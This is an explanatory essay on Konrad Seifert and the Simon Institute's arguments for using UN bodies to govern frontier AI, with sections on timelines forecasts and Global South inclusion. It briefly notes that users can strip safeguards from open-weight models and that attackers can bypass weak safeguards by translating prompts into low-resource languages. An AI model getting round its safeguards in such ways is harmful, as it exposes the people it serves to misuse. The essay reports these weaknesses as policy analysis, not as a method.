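# Konrad Seifert's case for the United Nations as a venue for managing AI risk

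## Who is Konrad Seifert, and which UN forums are at issue?

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI), a think tank in Geneva, in 2021 to help the United Nations and other international organisations deal with global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic. SI has since narrowed its work to AI. It works with diplomats on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Meanwhile, UN member states have created two bodies on AI, a panel of scientists and a dialogue among governments.

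Both bodies answer to the whole UN membership, most of which builds no frontier AI. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much such bodies can achieve, because a few companies in a few countries develop the frontier systems. Seifert has spent most of his career on the side that wants to work through multilateral organisations. But he has published little on AI, and most of it with co-authors, so it matters whether a claim is his own, shared with others, or his institute's position.

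### From effective altruism to AI diplomacy

Seifert came to the UN through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Stauffer and Seifert (2021) recount in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* that they met in 2014 as students of international relations and founded the group EA Geneva a year later. Seifert broke off his studies in 2016 to professionalise EA Geneva's projects. Stauffer then studied complexity science and advised the European Commission's research centre on the use of evidence in policy. For three years before SI existed, they led a working group at EA Geneva on how policymaking works and how to improve it. Seifert also co-founded Effective Altruism Switzerland and built it into an organisation with an annual budget of about half a million Swiss francs, according to the European Leadership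 Network's profile *Konrad Seifert*.

The "longterm" in SI's name refers to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue in *Longtermist political philosophy* that the standard case for this view is more robust for institutions, where SI works, than for individual action. "Simon" refers to Herbert Simon, the political scientist and economist who studied how people make decisions with limited knowledge and attention.

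SI began as a 24-month experiment. The founders planned to train diplomats and international civil servants to reason about unlikely but extreme events, build a network of such officials in Geneva, and research long-term policy. An early project was a table-top exercise on pandemic preparedness for people who work on the Biological Weapons Convention. Stauffer and Seifert gave themselves until mid-March 2023, after which a governing board, made up mostly of academics, would judge whether they had succeeded. When a reader asked what would happen if the board found that they had not, Seifert answered that it had full power over SI's existence. He added that one member, Ralph Hertwig of the Max Planck Society, saw the board's job as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases".

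The two had funding for themselves until the end of 2021 and were seeking between $113,000 and about $2 million more. SI's main known funders are Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,461,194 over two years under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as of July 2022.

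In the founding post, Stauffer and Seifert gave nuclear war and pandemics as examples of risks that need coordination between countries, and mentioned AI only in the footnote about Herbert Simon. SI turned to AI during 2022 and 2023, partly through disaster policy. UN member states were reviewing the Sendai Framework, their agreement on reducing disaster risk, and SI used the review to raise the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile by Digital Watch, a Geneva observatory of digital policy. SI also delivered a study for the review. The summary in *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes biotechnology and AI as the major drivers of accelerating change and places existential risk within the scope of the Sendai Framework.

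The other route was the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation then at the consultation stage. SI held three workshops in about six months on making the UN fit for the future, with academics, national delegates, companies and civil servants. According to the Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, the workshops pointed to AI governance as a priority for the Compact. SI then read other organisations' submissions up to 31 January 2023 and drafted a text to complement them, focusing on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The submission has no named author, so it is evidence of SI's direction, not of Seifert's personal views.

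SI narrowed its focus to AI governance in 2023, the year its trial period ended. Since then, Digital Watch reports, it has run briefings for permanent missions to the UN in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, and live demonstrations of what AI systems can do. It has also moved closer to advocacy. In 2021 the founders wrote that they did not plan to make policy recommendations in the foreseeable future. By 2024 SI was responding to successive drafts of the Compact, and in 2025 it was recommending designs for the UN's new AI bodies. According to a 2025 event notice, Luma's *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, SI's focus until September of that year was establishing a scientific panel with support from both the United States and China. The notice also praised SI's "neutral facilitation". SI has an interest in the success of the bodies it worked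 to establish, though it may still be neutral between the parties to a negotiation.

Seifert's current role is harder to establish. An undated European Leadership Network profile lists him as co-CEO of SI, but the same text was already online in May 2024. *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (2026), published in March 2026 by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, lists Stauffer as "Co-founder and Co-CEO". SI evidently still had more than one CEO at that point. The interview does not name the other holder, so co-CEO is Seifert's last known position, but it is not confirmed as his current one.

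### The public record

Seven items make up Seifert's traceable public record on these subjects.

- 29 March 2021, co-written. The founding post, with Stauffer, on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. They explain there why they chose international organisations over national governments, and why Geneva.
- 30 March to 1 July 2021, his own words. Replies to readers under the post, mostly about strategy: how a new institute earns the trust of officials, and when public campaigning backfires. He usually writes "we", for SI. He expected most of SI's potential impact to come 5 to 20 years later.
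- 14 September 2023, co-written. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), a briefing for UNDRR and partner organisations on which Seifert is the last of seven authors.
- 29 September 2023, his own spoken words. An interview with Francesco Pisano, the director of the UN Library in Geneva, for the podcast episode *Rapid technological change & future-proof policy making* (2023), from the UN Library & Archives Geneva. The subject was how to redesign multilateralism, and how to take future generations into account, before the UN's Summit of the Future. The published description asks whether AI will remain a tool "instead of becoming our masters", but that is the producers' question and tells us nothing about his answer.
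- November 2023, co-written. "Existential threats beyond the bomb", an essay for the European Leadership Network, a think tank on security policy. Seifert and four other members of its group on existential risk compare the dangers of nuclear weapons with those of newer technologies.
- 2024, his own spoken words, on a panel. An episode of the network's podcast "Ok, Doomer!" about AI and existential risk, which also covered AI in nuclear weapons systems and the question of which international institutions are best placed to regulate AI.
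- 2024, one of many signatories. A paper on how governments could reach scientific agreement about AI's risks. It grew out of a meeting of experts that July, which Oxford University's Martin School and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened, according to IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a page from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

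The UNDRR briefing shows how AI entered this body of work. Stauffer and colleagues started from an official catalogue of 302 hazards and asked which could escalate into a global catastrophe, using a literature review, 254 survey responses from experts and two rounds of consultation. They chose ten, including deadly pandemics, nuclear agents and armed conflict. They then added climate change and AI as processes that can create or amplify other hazards. They noted that the catalogue did not seem to cover AI hazards, so AI cannot have been selected from the 302 as the ten were. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about AI than the headline figures might suggest. SI also paid for the survey and the literature review.

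The latest statements found from Seifert on the subject date from 2024. Stauffer signed the 2025 paper by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, on behalf of SI. In the March 2026 interview, he also called the UN's efforts "a more legitimate and representative path" than the G7's efforts or the British AI safety summits. It is unclear whether Seifert would describe them the same way.

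### The UN's forums on AI

A universal forum is a body or process open to all 193 UN member states on equal terms. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is one. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and a co-chair of the Dialogue, described it in those terms at a press briefing covered in Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. An exclusive coalition is a smaller group of states, companies or both that chooses its own members. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is an example. Both kinds took up AI within roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), executives of frontier AI companies joined the G7 leaders at Évian in France, and the UN convened its entire membership in Geneva.

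The UN took six years to reach that meeting. In 2020, on the organisation's 75th anniversary, member states pledged to improve digital cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres built on the pledge in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, which led to the Global Digital Compact, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. In 2023 Guterres set up an advisory body on AI. Its final recommendations included a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and member states wrote both into the Compact, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the Compact at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration.

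The Compact committed states to create the two bodies but left their design open. In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead talks on the design, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Global Observatory calls the process "arduous". It ended on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted the two bodies' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote, as resolution A/RES/79/325.

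The first of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), has 40 members who serve three-year terms. UN News (2026) explains that they sit in a personal capacity and do not represent governments. The Panel is therefore not a universal forum, although a universal forum created it and receives its findings. Guterres picked the members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, Inquirer reports; a US representative complained that the selection was not transparent. The Panel synthesises existing studies of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and does no research of its own. The UN General Assembly limited its main product to one summary report a year, with thematic briefs where the Panel thinks them necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can describe a danger and the evidence on possible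 responses, but they cannot tell governments which response to choose. The Panel also gives an update on its work and hears views on it up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Panel's first report came out on 1 July 2026.

Five days later the second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), opened a two-day session in Geneva. The Panel presents its annual report there. Governments take part alongside stakeholders such as companies, researchers and civil society groups. According to the summary of the resolution in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*, they meet to discuss international cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned. The plenary programme in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* followed that mandate closely, with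 time for national and regional perspectives and a final exchange on the meeting's themes. López and her co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, are due to hold a second session in New York in May 2027, according to SDG News' *H.E. Egriselda López and H.E. Rein Tammsaar*.

Neither body can bind governments or companies. The Panel may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, with no power to make rules, inspect laboratories or penalise anyone. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. Binding limits on frontier AI would have to come from national legislation or a separately negotiated treaty, and UN Today wrote before the first Dialogue that a binding global regime "isn't imminent".

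## Why does Seifert think catastrophic risks need multilateral work?

Seifert gives his fullest answer in the founding post of March 2021, where he and Stauffer explained why SI would work with multilateral organisations. Some of their reasons concern whether the world needs bodies like the UN to reduce catastrophic risk. Others only explain why two people with a network in Geneva should start an institute there, and could hold even if the UN were a poor venue.

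### The reasons in the founding post

The founders begin the list with the claim that reducing global catastrophic risk is a "transgenerational global public good", citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A global public good benefits people across borders, and a transgenerational one also benefits people who are not yet born.

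Countries tend to supply too little of such goods. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of 50 countries. The total benefit is 50, but a country that pays alone gets back only 1, so each waits for another to act. A self-interested country acts alone only when its own benefit exceeds the cost, even if the world as a whole would gain. An agreement to share the cost can make the measure worthwhile for each country. Future generations, who may have the most to gain, cannot take part in the negotiations. Stauffer and Seifert concluded that these risks are especially neglected and that reducing them requires global coordination.

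This is a good argument for agreements between countries, but it does not show that every country has to join. If three countries can do most of the work of reducing a risk and would receive enough of the benefit, a deal among those three might work.

The founders next argued that many catastrophic risks arise between countries or need a joint response, giving nuclear war and pandemics as examples. The case for a universal forum is stronger for pandemics than for nuclear war, because a new pathogen can emerge almost anywhere and each country that joins a pandemic agreement adds something to it, while nuclear war depends on the few states that have the weapons. The founders do not say in the post which of the two AI resembles.

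The best argument for the UN in particular is that multilateral institutions provide neutral space and help governments exchange information. Stauffer and Seifert wrote that this facilitates bilateral as well as multilateral action. If so, the UN could be useful even where only two governments matter, because rivals can meet there without either hosting the other.

The founders also argued that international law, norms and standards affect policy in individual regions. This supports the case for the UN to the extent that the norms come from there, though smaller groups write standards too. The founders were cautious on this point, saying mainly that people need to understand these processes better and can do so by engaging with them.

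Geneva also offered access. Almost every government has representatives in the city, and the founders wrote that what happens there "ripples back to national governments". *International Policymaking for Longtermists*, an undated set of draft workshop slides by Stauffer, Seifert and Ammann, reports 3,236 meetings and 207,147 delegates a year. A small institute can evidently meet many diplomats there, but the post gives no evidence on how often those diplomats change policy at home.

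Stauffer and Seifert saw their work as a complement to national efforts, which they thought were heavily constrained by national security concerns. A government that sees military advantage in a technology will hesitate to limit it alone. But the same government also instructs its diplomats in Geneva. The workshop slides describe diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with other states while domestic politics limits what they can accept. Security concerns should therefore affect negotiations in Geneva too, perhaps in a milder form. The slides also include a question for participants about whether strengthening single governments, notably through their defence and security communities, might increase risk.

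The remaining reasons support only SI's choice of niche. Other longtermist organisations worked on policy in the United States or Britain, and marginally in the EU, so a newcomer could add more at the international level. This gap is weak evidence that the UN is effective, since others may have avoided international work because they thought it unpromising. The founders also chose Geneva because they had lived there since 2014 and estimated that local foundations held $17 billion, most of it unavailable to outsiders.

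The list in the 2021 post omits AI. It also includes no argument based on legitimacy or on the interests of the Global South, the developing countries that mostly build no frontier AI. Both arguments have since become central to the case for UN work on AI, so the post is not evidence that Seifert started from them.

### Could a few powerful countries do it alone?

In a 2022 update on its first year, the Simon Institute (SI) stated the main premise more strongly, writing that for "all key risks", no single country can bring about existential security, meaning a lasting low risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. A commenter whom SI addressed as Nuño questioned this, writing that the world might be in a decent position on AI policy if the United States, China and perhaps Britain avoided an AI arms race. He also doubted that the UN mattered much, because New START, a treaty limiting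 American and Russian nuclear weapons, did not come out of a UN framework, and the Biological Weapons Convention has a very small budget.

This objection is serious because Nuño could accept the whole public-goods argument and still prefer a deal among three countries. SI replied briefly, thanking him for "very reasonable critiques", saying that a full response was not the best use of its time, and accepting that he might remain undecided. In the same update, SI said it planned a separate post on the value of working with the UN. Nuño later wrote that he had set an "inhuman" bar for a young organisation, though he did not think his comments had been exactly wrong.

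Stauffer and colleagues come closer to an answer in the workshop slides, where they list three objections to multilateral work and reply to each. The objections and replies are bullet points in an unfinished draft, so they show more about which arguments Seifert and his co-authors had in mind than about how they would defend them.

One objection is that multilateralism is weak. In the slides, the authors put the UN's total budget at about 50 billion, compared with 80 billion for Switzerland and 4.8 trillion for the United States, and note that the conventions on biological and chemical weapons took a very long time to develop and remain limited. They reply that nothing else can replace multilateral institutions, because they offer unique instruments such as treaties, and that weakness leaves room for improvement. The point about treaties is only partly right, because two states can make a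 treaty on their own, as the United States and Russia did with New START.

Another objection is that national policy matters more. The slides list AI development and its military use among the issues that "depend on the decisions of a few countries". Stauffer and colleagues answer that national policy is necessary but most likely not sufficient, that it is wise to have several routes in case one closes, and that events in a small country can grow into a global catastrophe. They call this last point the weakest-link argument. It fits pathogens well, and it fits AI to the extent that dangerous systems can be built or misused outside the leading countries. The slides do not discuss whether this is possible.

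The slides also raise the objection that international policymaking is too slow for urgent problems. "True, but room for improvement" is the reply.

### What the later work adds on AI

In 2022 SI still worked on risk in general, partly to avoid seeming partisan. It budgeted for an AI governance team only in the most ambitious of three funding scenarios, at about 8 million Swiss francs.

By November 2023, AI was one of Seifert's main examples. In *Existential threats beyond the bomb*, an essay for the European Leadership Network, Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest (2023) start from nuclear weapons, which have stayed mainly with governments because they require vast industrial capacity. They argue that advances in biotechnology and AI may put similar destructive power within reach of small groups or even individuals. They also write that humanity's existence could come to depend on "a handful of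 cutting-edge laboratories voluntarily adhering to best practices", and that nobody has yet worked out what those practices are. One of their examples of a company cutting corners is failing to monitor the training runs of large AI models.

This gives Seifert a reason for outside control of AI that the 2021 post lacked. The measures in the essay are fairly specific:

- Laboratories would give the relevant authorities easy access to their internal safety tests and results.
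- Companies and funders would have to spend a third of their resources on research that exclusively advances safety, as defined by "globally representative expert committees".
- Governments would track critical materials in the supply chain, as they trace uranium.
- Developers and distributors would be legally liable for the consequences of their products, with costs that rise with a company's size and revenue.
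- For innovations too risky for open experimentation, there would be an international licensing regime alongside national regulators.

Most of this is work for national legislatures. Only the licensing regime and the expert committees clearly need an international body. Seifert and colleagues do not say who would run either of them, and their essay never mentions the UN. They say that the technologies affect everyone and that "underrepresented communities" need a say in decisions. This is the closest Seifert's traceable writing comes to an argument from inclusion. They suggest the modest steps of securing a firmer place on the international agenda and holding training sessions for parliamentarians. They also want advanced economies to help under-resourced governments build technical expertise.

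The essay's worked example is a benchtop machine that prints DNA, not an AI system. Background checks on buyers and screening of orders make sense for a physical device. The essay gives no equivalent for AI, such as having governments track chips or license training runs.

The two podcasts add less than their titles suggest because only their official descriptions are available as text. According to the UN Library & Archives Geneva, the 2023 conversation considered whether governments can still rely solely on "classical forms of decision making". The following August, Saltini and Seifert (2024) appeared in separate parts of an episode of *Ok, Doomer! The NEVER podcast* on AI. Seifert joined a panel with Ganna Pogrebna, a behavioural data scientist, and Nicolò Miotto, who works on arms control. They discussed how to limit the risks of AI, what role the UN and similar institutions should play,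 and how aware developers are of possible misuse. The description attributes no views to Seifert, so it shows that he discussed the UN's role in AI but not what he said.

### Insiders before campaigners

Seifert has been much more explicit about how to influence policy. In the 2021 thread he replied mostly to Michael Aird, who asked why SI wanted to build its capacity before pressing for particular policies.

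Seifert favoured insiders, who work within policy networks, over outsiders, who campaign in public. He wrote that an advocacy campaign's budget does not correlate with its success, especially in the United States, but that an advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions do correlate with performance. He cited SI's forthcoming papers and a review of how academics engage with policy. There is some doubt about cause and effect, since well-connected advocates may also choose campaigns they can win. The evidence also may not apply to the UN. According to the workshop slides, international organisations are less exposed to public pressure than national governments, although that difference would probably favour insiders.

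Aird countered that public campaigns had helped to create openings for action on climate change and civil rights. Seifert replied that public advocacy "doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". He meant that policymakers under pressure want to show that they are trying, and often do whatever looks best at the time. Pressure therefore helps only if someone has already worked out a good proposal. Otherwise, policymakers may adopt a bad one, and campaigners who later change their minds will find it hard to redirect public attention.

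He would therefore first earn the trust of officials, then develop proposals with them, and use public pressure, if at all, to get a finished proposal adopted. He also thought that SI had little use for mass campaigns because it dealt mostly with international civil servants, who are not elected. Aird pointed out that UN delegates answer to governments and that governments answer to voters. Seifert did not reply to that point in the thread.

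This order also explains why SI at first planned to make no policy recommendations. Seifert wrote that its advocacy would stay general for "the foreseeable future" and would probably become more concrete with "increasing experience and clout". In 2022 SI still said that it made no recommendations and that longtermists lacked robust policy ideas, especially at the international level. The November 2023 essay contains several recommendations, and by 2024 SI was making its own on the Global Digital Compact. This change seems to follow the original plan, though it came sooner than Seifert's wording might have suggested.

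### Is there enough time?

Trust takes years to build, and Seifert allowed 5 to 20 years for most of SI's impact, from 2026 to 2041. One milestone he had in mind was the reassessment of the 2030 Agenda, the UN's programme of development goals. He acknowledged that if an existential catastrophe happened very soon, SI could do little beyond helping key actors to coordinate, and that a new organisation had no sustainable way to act urgently.

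Forecasters have since come to expect advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI helps with the research.

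On that schedule, most of Seifert's 5 to 20 years would fall after the arrival of AI systems that do research better than people. The Global Dialogue's second session, in May 2027, would fall in the year the forecasters expect these systems, and the 2030 milestone would come about three years later. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning for AI under uncertainty, warns that plans that come to fruition after AI has transformed society "are likely to be significantly disrupted".

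The forecasts have changed a lot within a year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, then put the median date for automating software engineering, a more modest milestone, in mid-2028. By November he and his co-authors expected the superhuman researcher before that date. Lifland and colleagues admit that even their most aggressive model had put the chance of the current speed-up below 4%. The forecasts could change again, in either direction. But the latest change rests on measured progress at a leading company, and anyone planning for catastrophic risk should take seriously even a one-in-three chance of such AI before 2028.

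Seifert gave a partial answer in 2021, when he agreed with Aird's suggestion that longtermists need a portfolio, with some people working on openings that may come soon and others on later ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* supports this approach by disputing that effort clearly achieves more if powerful AI comes early. In its scenario where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, no binding international agreements on transformative AI exist when that AI emerges. A UN strategy that needs ten years would do little in that world, but could matter a good deal if progress slows or governments impose a pause.

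Some people would put much less into the slow part of the portfolio. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* accepts many of the essay's points but thinks most people should focus on short timelines, because those worlds are riskier and it is easier to plan for a near future in which less has changed. The portfolio argument shows that somebody should do slow work, but not how many people should, or whether the UN is the best place for them.

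The time objection to SI is also weaker now than it would have been in 2021, when Seifert expected SI to be able to take meaningful action within five years. Those years have passed, SI has its contacts, and the UN has a panel and a dialogue on AI. The forecasters also see a use for international cooperation, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But they lack time to negotiate one, so much depends on whether anyone has a workable draft ready when governments want to act. Seifert said in 2021 that moving quickly requires either having designs ready or working directly with policymakers.

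He also allowed for an exception, telling Aird that if "all you have is one shot", one might as well try public advocacy and hope that it pushes in roughly the right direction. Someone who accepts the November forecasts could reasonably think that this is the situation in 2027, but no available source shows whether Seifert thinks so.

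## What would including the Global South add to AI safety?

Reaching agreement among 193 governments takes longer than among three. If powerful AI could arrive within a year or two, the extra time needs a good reason, and the usual one is legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds. A rule has input legitimacy when people accept it because those it affects had a say in making it, and output legitimacy when they accept it because it solves the problem its makers set out to solve.

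Having a say in a rule is different from being made safer by it. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a test for dangerous capabilities and made their companies pass it before releasing a model. If the test worked, people in Kenya would be safer, although nobody there had a say in it. If all 193 UN member states instead adopted a declaration on safe AI and no company changed anything, everyone would have had a say but nobody would be safer. Something close to this happened in climate policy. Small island states with little economic power helped get the 1.5°C goal into the 2015 Paris Agreement, but global emissions were higher ten years later.

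The UN is much better at giving countries a say than at producing results. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says many of the countries that pushed for the Global Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, but also points to the UN's political deadlock and lack of money. These countries may deserve a say whether or not it makes anyone safer, but including them improves safety only if it changes what governments or companies do.

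### What the Simon Institute asked for

The Simon Institute's (SI) position on the Global South is easier to trace than Seifert's. In its 2023 submission to the Global Digital Compact, SI wrote that people everywhere "need to have a legitimate say in designing the future". Its proposals were mostly about how people could give input. It proposed scholarships for experts from low- and middle-income countries to visit leading AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London, and suggested that citizens' assemblies could supplement a UN board of AI experts.

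In April 2024 SI wrote a seven-page response to the Compact's first draft. The forum post *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (SebastianSchmidt, 2024) gives a self-described "imperfect summary" of the response. According to the post, SI found the draft ambitious and precise but thought four things were missing. The response is an institute document, not Seifert's own.

SI wanted the Compact to acknowledge that AI is not a single technology. If the text distinguished narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from advanced AI, governments could limit the most dangerous systems without blocking access to the rest. For example, no plausible safety limit on frontier AI would need to restrict AI screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for the disease, according to the United Nations'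 *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

SI's distinction does not resolve the harder case of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Panel explains that they let a country keep sensitive data at home and that the producer cannot withdraw access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the producer cannot see or stop the misuse. An advanced open-weight model may therefore be both a poor country's best route to independence and one of the first things a safety limit would restrict.

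SI also asked for red lines, thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. Five months later, the UN's advisory body on AI wrote in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), that red lines would be enforceable only with global buy-in and monitoring of compliance.

The third request was to acknowledge the Global South's contributions to the AI supply chain. The advisory body mentions critical minerals and training data as inputs that come from around the world. Recognition in a UN text is easy to grant, but a country that supplies a scarce input may also have bargaining power.

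Finally, SI criticised the draft for not specifying where and how the international community would make decisions about AI. The Panel and the Dialogue only partly fill this gap, since neither can make binding decisions.

### Which countries were absent?

The best-known figures on exclusion come from the same advisory body. Its members chose seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted the countries that were party to each:

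- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024)

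Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, and 118 countries were party to none.

| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The choice of sample almost guaranteed the figure of seven, because only G7 members could be party to the G7 statement. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it also depends on what the advisory body counted. The body left out regional initiatives and did not count a country as a party merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. It also excluded the UN's own texts, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI that all member states had a chance to shape.

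Draft slides on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, place nine of the top 60 AI nations among the 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives. The other 51 had joined at least one, so for someone who worries mainly about who builds frontier AI, the gap is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Brookings, in a critique of a leaked draft of the advisory body's report, called the rationale based on the figure of 118 thin. The advisory body accepted that selective groups make sense at an early stage, but thought that representation would matter more as AI governance matured.

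The count is now out of date, because the advisory body's sample ends in May 2024, before India's widely attended AI summit and the first Global Dialogue. A recount that included both would probably give a much lower number. The Panel repeated the old count in July 2026, citing UNCTAD, when it wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". In Devex's *Mind the AI gap*, from March 2026, Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation similarly says that forums such as the G7 and G20 exclude over 100 countries. Neither figure is a new count of the same kind.

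### From having a say to being safer

Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* gives the fullest argument that inclusion improves safety. She wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit. She argues that countries with a say in the rules are more likely to accept and apply them, which leaves fewer places where someone can build or misuse AI outside the rules.

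SI argues directly that people everywhere should have a say. Seifert comes close to this in his co-written 2023 essay, which mentions underrepresented communities. A universal forum can provide a formal say.

Adan argues that countries which take part early are more likely to stay committed, and that early talks without them can set terms they will later reject. SI's 2023 submission doesn't make this argument. Adan thinks, for example, that the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement faltered because excluded countries came to distrust them.

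These examples are fairly weak. The investment talks collapsed in 1998 after France, a participant, withdrew. The European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement in 2012, although the EU had helped to negotiate it. Distrust elsewhere may have contributed, but both efforts ended when a participant backed out. Adan also gives two counterexamples. Other countries copied the EU's data protection law without having had a say in it, and a plan for a minimum corporate tax began in the OECD and G20 before expanding to more than 130 countries. A rule can evidently succeed despite early exclusion, at least when outsiders have an economic reason to follow it.

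A government that accepts a rule may still be unable to apply it. According to the Panel's UN report, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and even most advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. SI's scholarships would help a little. The advisory body proposed a global fund for AI capacity and estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023.

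The last part of the argument, that wider participation closes gaps, has the most supporters. Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, argued in a report with contributors from countries including Nigeria, Bangladesh and Kenya that inclusion prevents regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. SI wanted interoperable safety standards for a similar reason, to avoid a race to the bottom. Seifert and his co-authors made the weakest-link argument only in general terms, and Adan applies it to AI. She writes that the consequences could be global if one country fails to stop the publication of a biological design tool that helps people make weapons. Such tools need comparatively little computing power, so many countries may already have enough to build them.

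For frontier AI, the evidence favours a small group of countries for now. According to the Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. A company that wants to escape the rules cannot easily move its largest training runs to a country without the necessary chips.

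Wide participation is worth more as capabilities spread. According to the UN advisory body's report, the most advanced systems are becoming more expensive while the cost of any given system falls. Two governments might therefore control a dangerous capability when it first appears and lose control of it a few years later. But if one careless country can undo the work of the rest, as the weakest-link argument holds, bringing in 150 countries isn't enough. The least willing government matters most, and a seat at a dialogue may do little to persuade it.

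Supporters of UN work on AI sometimes cite aviation as a precedent. An article in Tech Policy Press, published the week before the first Global Dialogue, credits the UN's aviation agency, established by governments in 1944, with contributing to a dramatic fall in accident rates. However, a state that ignores shared aviation standards can lose its routes because airlines need permission to land in other countries, whereas an AI model can cross a border as a download. The precedent supports common standards with consequences for breaking them, and the Global Dialogue cannot impose such consequences.

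Including the Global South could also help uncover safety failures, a benefit that depends much less on acceptance. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Attackers anywhere can exploit weak safeguards in one language by using a translation tool. SI noted in 2023 that AI incidents in low- and middle-income countries often go unreported. People who know these languages and payment systems can find failures that developers in California would miss. This is probably the strongest safety argument for including the Global South, but it mainly supports testing and incident reporting there. A universal forum could encourage both, but neither requires one.

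### Seats without power

Formal equality at the UN does not give governments equal influence over AI. The private sector produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and the Panel points out that many decisions about safeguards and release therefore happen inside companies. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) argues that competing approaches led by the United States, China and the UN are narrowing the choices of states with limited capacity. On this view, these states may have to choose between plans made by others even if they attend every meeting.

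The Panel says that countries without enough computing power, data and talent may need to pool what they have. It also suggests national and regional AI safety institutes and technical secondments for regulators. These would let governments contribute more than a vote, but nobody has yet committed the money for them on the scale the advisory body proposed.

### Who sits on the Scientific Panel?

The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight come from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

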